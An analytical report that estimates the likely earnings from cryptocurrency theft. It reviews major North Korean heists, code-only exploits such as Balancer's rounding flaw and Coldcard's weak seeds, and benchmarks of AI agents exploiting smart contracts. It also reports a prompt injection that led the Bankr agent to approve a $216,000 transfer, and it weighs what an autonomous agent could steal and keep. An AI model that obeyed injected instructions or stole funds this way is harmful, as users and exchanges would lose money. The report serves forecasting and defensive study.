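The largest past theft is a limited guide to the worst case, because a later theft can exceed it. Before October 2026 the record was about $1.5 billion, and the Binance theft was more than four times as large. The Pareto formula suggests that this was not especially surprising: a theft that breaks the record has a 23% chance of being at least 4.4 times the old one if α is 1, and a 14% chance if α is 1.33. The amount held by the largest exchange or bridge is a more useful upper limit than the largest past theft.

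All three figures describe successful thefts only, and if more than half of all attempts fail, the median attempt earns nothing.

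## What the largest North Korean thefts required

Four thefts that investigators attribute to North Korea brought in about $8.4 billion between February 2025 and October 2026. The victims were two exchanges, Bybit and Binance, and two DeFi services, Drift and KelpDAO. In at least three of the thefts, the thieves deceived staff into approving or installing something harmful, or took over computers that the victim relied on. The wallets and contracts then paid out as designed, without the thieves exploiting any flaw in a smart contract.

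These thefts raise the averages that a forecaster might apply to other thieves. A thief with the same technical skill but without the other things these operations needed would probably steal much less.

### Bybit

On February 21, 2025, thieves took about 400,000 ether from a Bybit cold wallet, which was kept offline and required several people to approve each transfer. They did this without stealing a key. According to Crystal Intelligence's *The 10 Biggest Crypto Hacks in History* (2025), they manipulated Bybit into approving a transaction that gave them control of the wallet. They had tampered with another company's interface that staff used to review transfers, so the approvers didn't understand what the transaction would do.

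Requiring several approvals protects a company against one careless or dishonest employee. It helps much less when all the approvers look at the same false information, because a single deception fools them all.

The thieves had probably practised the method they used at Bybit. In July 2024, staff at the Indian exchange WazirX approved a transaction that differed from what their interface showed, and the exchange lost $235 million. Crystal Intelligence found that this method matched the one used at Bybit, and investigators link both thefts to North Korea. The Bybit theft began on a Friday as the working day ended in the United Arab Emirates, where the company is based, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the Bybit theft to TraderTraitor but doesn't describe the method.

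### Binance

Most of what is public about the Binance theft comes from the company's incident report of November 3, 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), it began in June, when an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems was looking for an AI coding tool and installed a tampered version of a common developer program. Binance's security team caught the problem, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned his role and the names of his colleagues.

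In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a different engineer through an ordinary job site, where the engineer's profile mentioned Binance. The engineer had one interview with a supposed recruiter and another with the supposed chief executive of a company that didn't exist. After a live video call, he followed instructions to download a test assignment onto his work computer, and it contained malware that Binance's security software didn't detect.

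On October 20, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' computers. One belonged to the man they had reached in June. Nine days later they got into the internal service that signs Binance's withdrawals. Binance found no sign that any private key had leaked, because the attackers could have that service sign for them.

The thieves spent months preparing to steal $6.3 billion from Binance. TRM Labs, quoted in Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft*, estimated that most of the money left in about 20 minutes. The thieves had prepared 50 signed authorizations in advance, though Crystal Intelligence found that only one was valid. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that they first took almost $400 million, and took another $1.4 billion in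 bitcoin after Binance had begun to investigate. Binance said it lost time working out during the theft how to cut off the attackers' access. Token issuers and other companies froze close to $3 billion within a day, and Geller (2026), in *US cracks down on North Korean cryptocurrency-theft scheme, recovers more Binance funds*, reports further recoveries in November.

Binance first blamed the theft on one engineer's laptop, then announced "additional points of breach", according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers had destroyed their tools and traces as they went, so the company's explanation may change again.

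Specialists also disagree about how skilled the break-in was. Binance described the malware as "zero-day", which usually refers to a software flaw unknown to defenders. Will Dormann, who analyses software vulnerabilities, objected that employees had been talked into running a program that Binance's protection missed. Binance's co-founder Changpeng Zhao called some of the details embarrassing and wrote of serious security failures. Having just lost $6 billion, Binance had a reason to exaggerate the thieves' skill, and the facts it published support Dormann's account of how they got in. The next stage was harder, because the attackers had to learn how an unfamiliar company authorized its withdrawals and then imitate the process without setting off an alarm.

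### Drift and KelpDAO

The theft from Drift in April 2026, worth about $285 million, took the longest known preparation of the four. The attackers spent about six months building relationships with people connected to the project, partly in person. Greig also mentions fake companies. Someone, either a North Korean or an intermediary working for them, had to travel to those meetings and keep up a false identity through months of conversation. None of the other three thefts is known to have needed this.

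KelpDAO lost about $292 million on April 18. The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers suspected of $382m crypto heist* (2026) reports KelpDAO's explanation that attackers compromised two servers hosted by LayerZero, whose technology carries messages between blockchains. A smart contract can't read what has happened on another blockchain, so when someone moves a token across, the receiving contract relies on outside computers to confirm that the message about the transfer is genuine. If those computers confirm a false message, the contract releases the tokens as programmed.

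It is less clear how the attackers got into the servers, and they may have deceived someone as part of it. Based on the published facts, though, the KelpDAO theft is the closest of the four thefts to a purely technical break-in.

LayerZero soon attributed the theft to "a highly sophisticated state actor", probably North Korea's Lazarus Group. Henri Arslanian, a co-founder of an investment firm, wrote that no other group had the expertise and "muscle power" for it. LayerZero had the same motive as Binance to emphasize the thieves' skill, and Arslanian's remark is an opinion. The FBI's later attribution of the theft to TraderTraitor is better evidence of who did it, but it doesn't show that nobody else could have done it.

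Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports that, according to TRM Labs, the attackers in both April thefts appear to have used AI to choose targets and design exploits. Specialists were struck that these thefts were so much more sophisticated than earlier ones, but extra staff or practice could also explain the improvement. Even if TRM is right, people still had to attend the meetings in the Drift theft.

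### The four thefts compared

| Theft | Access route | Preparation time | People needed | Smart contract flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit, February 2025, $1.46 billion | Tampered signing interface made by another company | Not given by the FBI or Crystal Intelligence | Bybit's own staff, deceived into approving the transfer | None |
| Binance, October 2026, $6.36 billion | Fake job interview, then staff computers and the signing service | Nearly five months | Someone to play a project director, a recruiter and a chief executive | None |
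| Drift, April 2026, $285 million | Fake companies and personal relationships | About six months | Someone able to meet the targets in person | None in Greig's account |
| KelpDAO, April 2026, $292 million | Servers that confirmed messages between blockchains | No date, but TRM describes staging well in advance | No deceived staff reported | None; the contract acted on a false message |

None of these accounts gives the number of attackers. The three characters in the Binance interviews could have been three people or one. The same people or others wrote the malware and studied the signing system.

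Attackers went through a supplier in the Bybit and KelpDAO thefts and in two other large ones. In 2024 they reached the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin through an employee of Ginco, which made DMM's wallet software, and took about $308 million. At Bitget in September 2026, the attackers used a flaw in another company's security product to obtain internal passwords, then sent false withdrawal commands. Crystal Intelligence reports that Bitget suspects a North Korean group. Attacking suppliers gives a thief more ways in, because every company whose software an exchange trusts is a possible route to its money.

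The Bitget theft also shows that software flaws still matter in thefts this large. The attackers got their access through a flaw in a security product. Finding or obtaining that flaw counts as exploitation skill in the usual sense, even though the flaw wasn't in a smart contract.

None of the ten largest exchange thefts on Crystal's list began with a flaw in a smart contract, partly because of what the list covers. Exchanges mostly keep their coins in wallets they control with keys, so a thief has to get at the keys or at whoever can use them. DeFi services keep their money in contracts, but Crystal leaves out the large thefts from bridges such as Ronin and Wormhole.

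### The organization behind the thefts

The joint *Alert* from Japan's National Police Agency, the FBI and the US Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center, issued after the DMM Bitcoin theft, treats TraderTraitor as part of the Lazarus Group. Financial Express' *What is TraderTraitor?* (2026) cites a monitoring team from 11 countries, which describes TraderTraitor as a state cybercrime unit that began under North Korea's spy agency. The US government says the Lazarus Group was created as early as 2007.

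Analysts describe TraderTraitor's members as experienced but give no reliable headcount. Michael Barnhart of the security firm DTEX, quoted in The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world's best, experts say*, calls it North Korea's most capable group focused on money. He says its members include some of the most experienced people from the country's older financial hacking units. This would explain why the same methods keep recurring. In 2024, a fake recruiter tricked the Ginco employee with a malicious coding test two months before the theft from DMM Bitcoin, and a similar approach worked at Binance two years later.

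Modern Consensus' *North Korean Hackers ‘Industrialized’ Crypto Theft* reports that CertiK found fewer North Korean attacks in recent years, aimed at the most valuable targets.

North Korea also places people inside companies under false identities. According to an FBI notice of October 13, 2026, North Koreans secretly take jobs at technology and financial firms in the United States and elsewhere, send their pay home and steal sensitive data. Antena 3's *Gaura neagră a internetului* (2026) reports that, the day before the Binance theft, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on ten people and one organization over such schemes.

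Nothing in Binance's account suggests that a planted worker helped. The attackers in that case pretended to be employers and deceived real employees. Planted workers give the state a second source of income and possibly some knowledge of how such companies operate, but they don't appear to have been necessary for any of the four thefts as investigators have described them.

State protection probably matters more. US authorities know the group's methods and have identified some of its members, but Antena 3 notes that North Korea's protection makes them extremely difficult to punish. By contrast, US prosecutors charged three people over a scheme reportedly connected to the $477 million theft from the exchange FTX in 2022. The FBI blames TraderTraitor for four thefts in 29 months, from DMM Bitcoin, Bybit, KelpDAO and Binance. A gang that American or Japanese police could arrest would have had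 trouble staying together after the first theft.

The state can also pay people who are not yet earning anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people worked full time on Drift for six months at a cost of $100,000 a year each. Their labour would cost $500,000, less than 0.2% of the amount stolen. Even 57 failed operations at the same cost would have added up to only $28.5 million, a tenth of what the Drift theft brought in. That cost would not deter a government. A small group with no savings might find it much harder, because it would have to support itself for months, possibly years, before its first success.

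### Failed attempts

Binance says it stopped 57 North Korean attempts to break into its systems or compromise its employees in 2026. They included fake job offers, malware disguised as developer tools, tampered browser extensions and malicious video-conferencing software. Companies seldom publish information about failed attacks, which the formula for expected earnings requires.

If the theft was the 58th attempt, the success rate was 1.7%, but a single success is too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if the attempts had been independent and equally likely to work, a true rate anywhere from about 0.04% to 9% would be consistent with the result.

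The attempts weren't independent, however. Binance caught the June intrusion, so the company may well count it among the 57. But the attackers learned from that intrusion who worked on the wallets, and in October they took over the same engineer's computer. Counting June as a failure and October as a success treats one operation as two separate attempts.

It is also unclear what counts as an attempt. Zhao wrote that the attackers appeared to have targeted hundreds of employees and systems over many months or even years, and had compromised only a few. If every approach to one person were an attempt, the success rate would be far below 1.7%. The definition doesn't change expected takings as long as the success rate and the number of attempts both use it, because ten times as many attempts with a tenth of the chance give the same result. It does affect the estimate of costs, because an unanswered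 message takes almost no work and two rounds of fake interviews take much more.

Binance could count only the attempts it noticed. Including any strange messages that employees ignored and didn't report would lower the success rate, while including any undiscovered intrusions would raise it. Binance also benefits from a high count of attempts, which makes its security team look busy and effective, and it decides for itself which attempts to attribute to North Korea.

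The most serious problem is that the figure of 58 attempts comes from the company that suffered the largest theft on record. Dividing $6.36 billion by 58 gives about $110 million per attempt, which would make attacking exchanges extremely profitable, but this leaves out the failed attacks on companies that lost nothing. A forecaster would need the number of attempts against every target, which nobody has published.

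Chainalysis puts the average loss in a North Korean attack in 2026 at $185 million, as Greig reports. Dividing TRM's total of $7.4 billion by that average suggests roughly 40 successful thefts. If 20 companies had each stopped 57 attempts, the success rate across the industry would be about 3.4%, and with 100 companies it would be about 0.7%. Both company counts are guesses, and smaller firms probably face fewer attempts and catch a smaller share of them.

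The 57 blocked attempts suggest that even an experienced group fails repeatedly against a well-defended company, and that this group could withstand the failures and keep trying. They are weaker evidence of how likely an attempt is to succeed.

### Separating exploitation skill from the other inputs

One way to sort the inputs is by which thefts would have failed without each one. Without deception, the attackers would not have got into Binance or Drift the way they did, and Bybit's staff would not have approved the transfer. Only the KelpDAO theft might still have gone ahead.

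All four needed some technical skill. The thieves tampered with the interface that Bybit used, wrote malware that Binance's software missed, and took over LayerZero's servers. Much of this skill involved understanding how a company works. Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos describes the group as expert at working out how a company's systems and staff approve transfers of money. Benchmarks such as CyberChainBench test a narrower skill, finding and exploiting mistakes in contract code, so a high score is weak evidence that the same system could have carried out the Binance theft.

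The Binance and Drift thefts required patience. At Binance, the attackers lost their first foothold in June and came back three months later with a different approach to a different person. Only the Drift theft required meeting people in person. An AI agent might manage the messages and perhaps even a video interview, but it would have needed a person to go to the meetings.

State backing wasn't strictly necessary for any single step, and thieves with no known state support have taken hundreds of millions of dollars from exchanges. Crystal Intelligence lists six of the ten largest exchange thefts as confirmed or suspected North Korean work. South Korea's intelligence service told lawmakers in 2018 that North Korea might also have been behind a seventh, that year's $534 million theft from the Japanese exchange Coincheck. The other three thefts, from Mt. Gox, FTX and BitMart, all happened by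 2022, and the largest was the $477 million taken from FTX. The five largest exchange thefts since May 2024 all involve confirmed or suspected North Korean groups. Exchanges may have improved their security so much that only a well-funded and protected team can still rob them on this scale. Investigators may also have become more willing to name North Korea.

State backing doesn't guarantee a large theft either. If North Korean groups carried out about 40 successful thefts in 2026, then the thefts from Binance, Bitget, Drift and KelpDAO account for nearly all of the $7.4 billion, and the other 36 averaged roughly $2 million each. That estimate combines two firms' figures, and rounding alone could put it anywhere from under $1 million to over $3 million. Still, it is close to the $1.6 million to $1.8 million that other thieves averaged in the first half of the year. The same state backed the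 small thefts and the large ones, so the difference probably came from the choice of target and the months of work spent reaching it.

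## Thefts that exploit code alone

Even KelpDAO, which looked like the most technical of the four large North Korean thefts, seems to have started with a deceived person. According to Xakep's *DeFi-проекты потеряли $1,3 млрд из-за взломов в 2026 году* (2026), the attackers tricked a LayerZero developer and used the developer's session keys to access the company's servers. To see what exploitation skill earns without deception, a forecaster has to look at thefts that needed only a mistake in a smart contract or in how a wallet generates its keys.

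Thefts that exploit code alone are frequent and mostly small. TRM Labs counted 125 smart contract exploits among the 207 hacks of the first half of 2026. Stolen keys and break-ins at companies accounted for about 15% of the hacks but 76% of the money. That leaves about $233 million for everything else, including $24 million taken in a robbery by physical force. Even if smart contract exploits brought in all of the remaining $209 million, they averaged only about $1.7 million each. Blockaid's figures, reported in CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* (2026), also show that nearly four in five attacks exploited code, while misuse of privileged keys accounted for about $790 million of the $1.1 billion total.

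### Balancer's rounding error

Balancer is a DeFi service where people trade tokens against pools that other users fund. On November 3, 2025, attackers drained its pools on nine blockchains in just over an hour. Balancer's own review put the loss at $121.1 million, according to AMBCrypto, and BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts it at more than $125 million.

Smart contracts calculate in whole units of a token, so they have to round fractions up or down. Rounding 1,000,000.9 down to 1,000,000 loses less than a millionth of the value, but rounding 1.9 down to 1 loses nearly half. Rekt's *Balancer* traces the theft to a step that always rounded down. The developers had commented in the code that the effect was "expected to be minimal", but the attackers created conditions in which it was significant. BlockSec found that the accumulated errors distorted the price of the pool's own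 token, which let the attackers take out more than they put in.

Professional auditors had noticed the same rounding behavior in a related type of pool four years earlier. *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes three reviews the firm made of Balancer in 2021. In October of that year, it found the behavior but could not tell whether anyone could profit from it, and filed it as "undetermined severity". In September 2022 it reviewed the pools that attackers later robbed, but the mathematics library containing the flaw was outside the agreed scope. Trail of Bits has a reason to stress how hard such flaws are to judge, since it missed the importance of this one. But its account is plausible, and it suggests that noticing a flaw can be much easier than working out how to make money from it, a difficulty AI agents have also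 had.

Once somebody has worked that out, other thieves can reuse the method. Thieves used rounding errors to empty the lending service Hundred Finance in 2023, and Trail of Bits reports that the same flaw then cost several other services money, including Sonne Finance in one of the largest hacks of 2024. In 2026, according to Xakep, a flaw in Cosmos EVM, software that several blockchains share, cost three of them $20.8 million in total, and thieves robbed the VerusCoin bridge twice for $19.14 million. An agent that can recognize a published flaw in another contract may therefore earn something without discovering anything new, though it would compete with everyone else who had read about the flaw.

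### Coldcard's predictable keys

The Canadian company Coinkite makes Coldcard, a small device that keeps bitcoin keys offline. Coldcard creates its keys from a seed, a random number so large that nobody can guess it. The design calls for 128 bits of randomness, or 2^128 possible seeds, a number with 39 digits.

In March 2021 a software update enormously reduced the number of possible seeds. WuBlockchain explains in *Coldcard's Five-Year Vulnerability* that Coinkite's developers had turned off the setting for a general-purpose random generator because they meant to use the chip's own. A library checked whether the setting existed, but not whether it was on or off, so the device fell back on a software generator that started from the chip's identifier and clocks. The seeds still looked random, and nobody reported the flaw for five years.

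Coinkite estimated that seeds from its older models had about 40 bits of randomness, or roughly 1.1 trillion possibilities. Someone who could test a million candidates a second would try them all in about 13 days. With 128 bits, the same search would take about 10^25 years. Coinkite puts its newer models at about 72 bits, which would take 150 million years to search at the same rate, though someone who knew more about a particular device could narrow the search.

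On July 30, 2026, about $70.2 million in bitcoin left 1,196 addresses within 41 minutes, according to ThaiCERT's *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Vulnerability Linked to Bitcoin Theft* (2026). The thief needed neither the Coldcard devices nor contact with their owners, because the devices' software and the list of bitcoin addresses are both public. Analysts at Galaxy Research then identified two more waves of transfers and, on August 3, what looked like a fourth. WuBlockchain puts the total for all four at about 1,816 bitcoin from 5,294 addresses, assuming the waves don't overlap, which is about $118 million at the price Galaxy's estimates imply. Fortune (2026) gave a figure of $116 million, and Halborn, a security company, gave more than $130 million.

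All of these totals are inferred from patterns in the transfers. Galaxy had not confirmed that a faulty Coldcard generated each address, and when WuBlockchain covered the thefts, nobody had publicly rebuilt a victim's seed and matched it to an emptied address. The flaw itself certainly exists, because engineers at the payments company Block found it in the code.

The average address lost about $22,000, far less than a successful attack on a DeFi service usually brings in. The thief became rich by exploiting one flaw thousands of times. Software is good at such repetitive work, and the Coldcard theft may be the closest human precedent for what a capable agent could do alone.

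Whether the thief used AI is disputed. According to a column in The National (2026), Coinkite believes that the thief found the flaw with an AI model. After the theft, users claimed that two AI tools had found the faulty code, one in about eight minutes and the other in about 20. WuBlockchain points out that nobody has independently reproduced those tests, and that there is no evidence the thief used AI. The users also knew there was a flaw to find, which makes a search much easier. Coinkite's belief is weak evidence too, because a company that overlooked its own mistake for five years looks better if only a powerful new tool could have found it.

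People also suspected AI in a larger theft that September. Liquid Network, a separate blockchain for faster bitcoin payments, issues a token for each bitcoin that users deposit. TechRadar's *Liquid Network halts new transactions* reports that hackers obtained about 4,000 of these tokens without depositing anything and redeemed them for real bitcoin worth about $320 million. Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream’s Liquid Network* cites only timing as evidence for AI, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. OpenAI rated the model as its first that could find and exploit unknown flaws unaided. Protos could not establish which bug the hackers had used.

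### Losses compared with the money at stake

Other things being equal, theft from DeFi should rise when DeFi holds more money. Total value locked, the market value of the assets in DeFi contracts, was about $119 billion in December 2025, up from less than $40 billion at its low point in 2023, according to DefiLlama figures republished by the exchange MEXC. In earlier years, similar growth brought more theft. But Chainalysis found that hacking losses stayed low in 2024 and 2025 while the value recovered, and read this as a possible sign of better security, The Block reported.

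Chainalysis also suggested that thieves had turned to personal wallets and exchanges instead. If thieves merely changed targets, the flaws in contracts may still be there for an agent to exploit, whereas an agent will find little to steal if developers have fixed them.

The 2026 figures support the security explanation for large projects, though not for DeFi as a whole. Xakep puts DeFi losses in the first eight months of the year at $1.3 billion or more, which is not low. But for the first time, stolen keys and administrator access caused more of the damage than contract flaws did. Thieves who deceive a developer for six months probably do so because the code gives them no easier way in. Trail of Bits likewise thinks attackers turned to obscure arithmetic errors because simpler flaws had become scarce.

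TRM's count of hacks of all kinds rose from 83 in the first half of 2025 to 207 in the first half of 2026, mostly because of smart contract exploits. Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* (2026) reports a widespread suspicion that AI is behind the rise, especially in attacks on smaller or older contracts. It adds that AI also helps researchers notice suspicious transactions, so part of the increase may be better detection. Both explanations could be true, and the counts don't show how much each contributed.

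Protos also reports an estimate by Pigi Finance that exploits of DeFi services cost 3.37% of DeFi assets a year. That can't be the recent loss rate in dollars, because on the $119 billion locked in December it would mean about $4 billion a year, more than Chainalysis counted for all cryptocurrency theft in 2025. The estimate covers five years and may give small services the same weight as large ones. Doubling the $209 million ceiling for the first half of 2026 gives $418 million, or about 0.35% of the value locked in December. This rate is rough because the value locked changes a lot. In Aave, a lending service that the KelpDAO thieves used, it fell by $6.28 billion in 48 hours.

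The $209 million is also an upper bound on what agents could have earned in those six months by beating human thieves to the same contract flaws, or about $35 million a month for all of them combined. It excludes the Coldcard and Liquid thefts, which exploited flaws in a device and in a blockchain's own software. Those two thefts took about $438 million before any returns, about twice as much as all the smart contract exploits of the first half. A forecast that counts only smart contracts would therefore miss most of the money that software flaws exposed in 2026.

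### What AI agents stole in simulation

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic and the research programme MATS, published SCONE-bench, a test that measures an agent's success in dollars. It contains 405 smart contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025, and leaves out thefts that depended on deception or stolen keys. Like CyberChainBench, SCONE-bench runs on copies of blockchains as they stood at a past date. The agent gets the contract's source code and an hour to write a working exploit. It succeeds if it ends up with at least 0.1 more ether, or the equivalent coin on another blockchain, than it started with.

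The team reported three results, which differ by a factor of about 150,000 from largest to smallest.

| Contracts tested | Number | Exploited | Simulated take | Take per contract tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All past exploits, ten models | 405 | 207 | $550.1 million | $1.36 million |
| Exploits after the models' training data ended, three models | 34 | 19 | $4.6 million | $135,000 |
| Recent contracts with no known flaw, two models | 2,849 | 2 | $3,694 | $1.30 |

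The $550.1 million mostly measures what human thieves had already found. Thieves had robbed all 405 contracts, so the agents never spent time on a secure one. Each of the ten models also had eight tries at each contract, and a contract counted as solved if any of the 80 runs succeeded. The models may have read about some of the attacks in training, but that doesn't seem to have helped them much, since they solved 51% of all the contracts and 56% of the newer ones.

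If the stated cutoff dates are right, the models could not have learned about the thefts from the 34 newer contracts in their training data. The $4.6 million total adds up the best result on each contract. The best single model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with $3.7 million from 13 of the 20 contracts it was eligible for. Two contracts supplied 92% of the $4.6 million, and the other 17 that yielded money came to about $370,000, or roughly $22,000 each.

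In one of the two, FPC, the amount taken depended on how fully the agent exploited the flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it drained every trading pool that held the vulnerable token. A test that records only success or failure would have scored them equally.

The $3,694 comes from a different search, in which the team ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 tokens with no known flaws. The search took place in October 2025, and developers had launched all the tokens on one blockchain in the previous six months. Each agent found two usable flaws. Running GPT-5 over every contract once cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218, or $109 per flaw.

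This figure most resembles new income because the agents had to find the vulnerable contracts themselves. A thief doesn't have a list of contracts that someone else will rob. The scan brought in $1.30 and cost $1.22 per contract. Applying the $135,000 figure to every contract on a blockchain would assume that more than half of them were vulnerable and held a lot of money.

Still, a more determined thief could probably have earned more than $3,694. The scan covered only contracts that had no known flaw in October, so it excluded any that thieves had already robbed. It also checked each contract on only one day. One of the two flaws would have paid nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to take, instead of about $2,500. An agent watching new contracts all year might have reached some of the 34 before the human thieves did, but it would have had to be quick, since thieves took $9.6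 million from one contract in SCONE-bench about two and a half hours after its launch.

The simulation may also overstate what agents could steal, because each one started with a million coins. In ether, that was worth more than $3 billion in mid-November 2025. Not every exploit needs money up front, since a thief can borrow large sums for the length of a single transaction, but an agent without savings might not have been able to carry out some of the simulated thefts. On the other hand, SCONE-bench counts only what the agent ends up with in the blockchain's main coin, so its figures already account for the cost of selling obscure tokens.

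Xiao and colleagues calculated that the simulated take on the 2025 contracts had risen from about $5,000 to $4.6 million over the previous year, doubling every 1.3 months. The trend is fragile because it depends mostly on when models became able to exploit two particular contracts. The share of contracts solved rose from 2% to 56%, which is better evidence of improving skill. That share can't grow much further, and neither can the take, because the benchmark contains a fixed amount of money. Over four generations of Anthropic's models, the computing needed for a typical successful exploit also fell by about 70%.

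### Later tests and real attacks

OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released the benchmark EVMbench in February 2026. It contains 120 flaws that human auditors had reported in contests. The best agent at finding the flaws found 45.6% of them, and the best at exploiting them succeeded on 72.2% of a selected subset. The three companies concluded that finding a flaw was the main obstacle and exploiting it was comparatively easy.

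In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, researchers from Zhejiang University and BlockSec tested that conclusion on 22 thefts that happened after the release of every model they used. The best agent identified the flaw in 65% of the cases it completed. But none of five agents profitably exploited any of the 22, even with six hours for each. The agents either read code and queried the blockchain without settling on a plan, or gave up after several failed transactions. They often could not chain together the loans, approvals and trades that the attack required.

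Claude Opus 4.6 solved none of the 22 contracts in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, even though its predecessor had solved 13 of 20 in SCONE-bench. The agents in SCONE-bench had more help. They were given money, a summary of the contract's balances, a tool for finding the best route between tokens, and several tries. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, the agents had to find the blockchain data and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. EVMbench's own experiments also suggest that help matters, since hints from people raised an agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%.

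An agent acting without human backing would have to build such tools or download them. That is probably easier than exploiting contracts, so zero successes in 110 runs understates what a well-equipped agent could do. The test was also small enough that an agent with a 10% chance of exploiting each contract would fail on all 22 about one time in ten. The researchers ran it in early March 2026, before the release of much stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra. BlockSec sells audits, so it has some interest in finding that AI can't replace auditors, and Anthropic sells models that it recommends to defenders. But both teams tested their agents against actual balances on a copy of a blockchain, so neither result depends much on the researchers' judgment.

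In the clearest real case from 2026 involving an AI agent and stolen money, the agent was the target. CryptoPotato reports that in May, hackers slipped instructions to an agent belonging to the service Bankr and got it to approve a transfer of about $216,000. An agent that stole money would have to protect it from other thieves, some of whom specialize in fooling agents.

### Competition for the same flaws

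Other hackers exploited both of the new flaws that the agents found in October 2025 within a week of their discovery, so an agent that waited that long to act would have earned nothing from either. An anonymous white hat, a hacker who breaks in to protect the owners, rescued the money in one contract while Xiao and colleagues were still arranging to do so. An attacker took about $1,000 from the other contract four days after the agents found its flaw.

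Rival agents also split the income, while each pays the full cost of scanning. If two equally fast agents scanned the same 2,849 contracts, each could expect to earn about $0.65 per contract but would still pay $1.22 to scan it, so both would lose money. If the cost of a scan fell by 70%, to about $0.37, three agents could share the finds and each make a small profit, but with a fourth, all of them would lose money. Cheaper computing therefore doesn't guarantee higher earnings for each agent, because it may attract more agents.

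A thief can also lose the money during the theft. Transactions usually wait in a public queue before a blockchain records them. Bots watch this queue, and when they see a profitable transaction they can send their own version with a higher fee so that it goes first. This practice, called front-running, works against honest traders and thieves alike. Rescuers used it within minutes of detecting the Balancer attack. CertiK found that one bot operator intercepted about $12 million on the Berachain blockchain and promised to return it. Six other white hats saved about $3.86 million, according to The Block's *Balancer plans to distribute $8 million in recovered funds*. In total, the attackers lost about $16 million of their $121 million this way.

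Rescuing funds can also earn money. Balancer proposed giving the six white hats 10% of what they had saved, up to $1 million per operation, so the largest rescue, $2.68 million, would have earned $268,000. To collect, the rescuers had to prove their identity and pass sanctions checks, and those who had made rescues on the Arbitrum blockchain gave up their reward rather than do so. An agent with no legal identity would also go unrewarded, so it would find it easier to profit from theft than from rescue. The Liquid hackers instead kept about $47 million as a "reward", according to Greig's *'White hat' hackers take $47 million bounty after $320 million crypto theft* (2026). Charles Guillemet, technology chief of the wallet maker Ledger, doubted that real security researchers would drain a bridge before asking to talk (CryptoPotato, *Supposed White-Hat Hackers Drain $320 Million in BTC From Liquid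 Network*, 2026).

Coinkite publicly warned Coldcard owners of the flaw about 30 hours after the first wave of thefts, and owners then had to move their coins before someone else stole them. The first of the four waves took about 60% of the total bitcoin stolen. Galaxy thought the same operator was probably behind the second wave, but the third looked different enough that another thief may have found the same weakness. Smaller copycats also joined in.

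Defenders can use the same models as thieves, but a single review is a poor use of them. A few weeks before the theft, Coinkite had run one of the best available models over the code that contained the flaw, and the model found nothing wrong. If each review has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, 20 reviews will find it 88% of the time. At a few dollars per review, Coinkite could have afforded hundreds. The column in The National argues that AI favors the attacker, who needs to find only one flaw, while the defender has to find them all. Defenders do have that disadvantage, but Coinkite had only its own products to check, whereas a thief has to search many products without knowing which of them is broken.

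If developers scan their contracts before launch, the remaining flaws will increasingly be ones that models miss. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, all or nearly all agents identified the flaw in six of the 22 thefts, and a routine scan would probably have prevented those thefts. No agent spotted the flaw in four others. Scanning won't help contracts that nobody maintains. Xiao and colleagues tried to reach the developers of two vulnerable contracts, but found no way to contact one and got no reply from the other. Blockaid counted about five thefts from outdated contracts in May and June 2026.

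## How much is frozen or returned

The share thieves keep depends first on how much is frozen or returned, which varies widely between thefts. Issuers and other companies froze about 45% of what thieves took from Binance, most of it within roughly an hour. After the Bybit theft, they froze less than 4%. The hackers who robbed the Liquid Network returned 85% of the money.

### Who can freeze stolen money

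A stablecoin's issuer has special permissions over the contract that records who owns the tokens. The issuer can block an address, and whoever holds that address's private key can then no longer move the tokens.

Issuers differ in what they can do after that. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, told US investigators that it can't transfer tokens out of a blocked address, according to Coin Insider's *DOJ Seeks $1.1B USDC Forfeiture Linked to Binance Hack*. It can only issue replacements. The administrators of USD1, a stablecoin linked to the Trump family's company World Liberty Financial, can change recorded balances directly, as Financial Watch's *USD1 Administrator Moves $27.8 Million From Binance Hacker Wallet* (2026) explains. They can therefore take tokens from a thief without his key.

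Bitcoin and ether have no issuer who could freeze or return them. After the Binance theft, Ripple froze $40.5 million of its dollar token but could do nothing about $296 million of XRP, an older coin associated with the company. Ether held on some newer networks is an exception. Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, has a committee with emergency powers, which took about $30 million of ether and Arbitrum's own token out of the attackers' wallet that night. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) gives both examples, relying mainly on TRM Labs.

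Issuers don't always use these powers. Kubinec (2026) reports in *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift* that critics faulted Circle for not freezing money from the April 2026 Drift theft. Six months later, Circle blocked the Binance money voluntarily, two weeks before a court ordered it to.

### The race at Binance

The thieves began emptying Binance's wallets at about 20:05 UTC on October 29. According to TRM, Tether, which issues USDT, froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main transfer, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) reports that Ari Redbord of TRM said $2.4 billion was blocked in roughly the first hour. By 00:30, TRM had counted $2.67 billion in frozen stablecoins.

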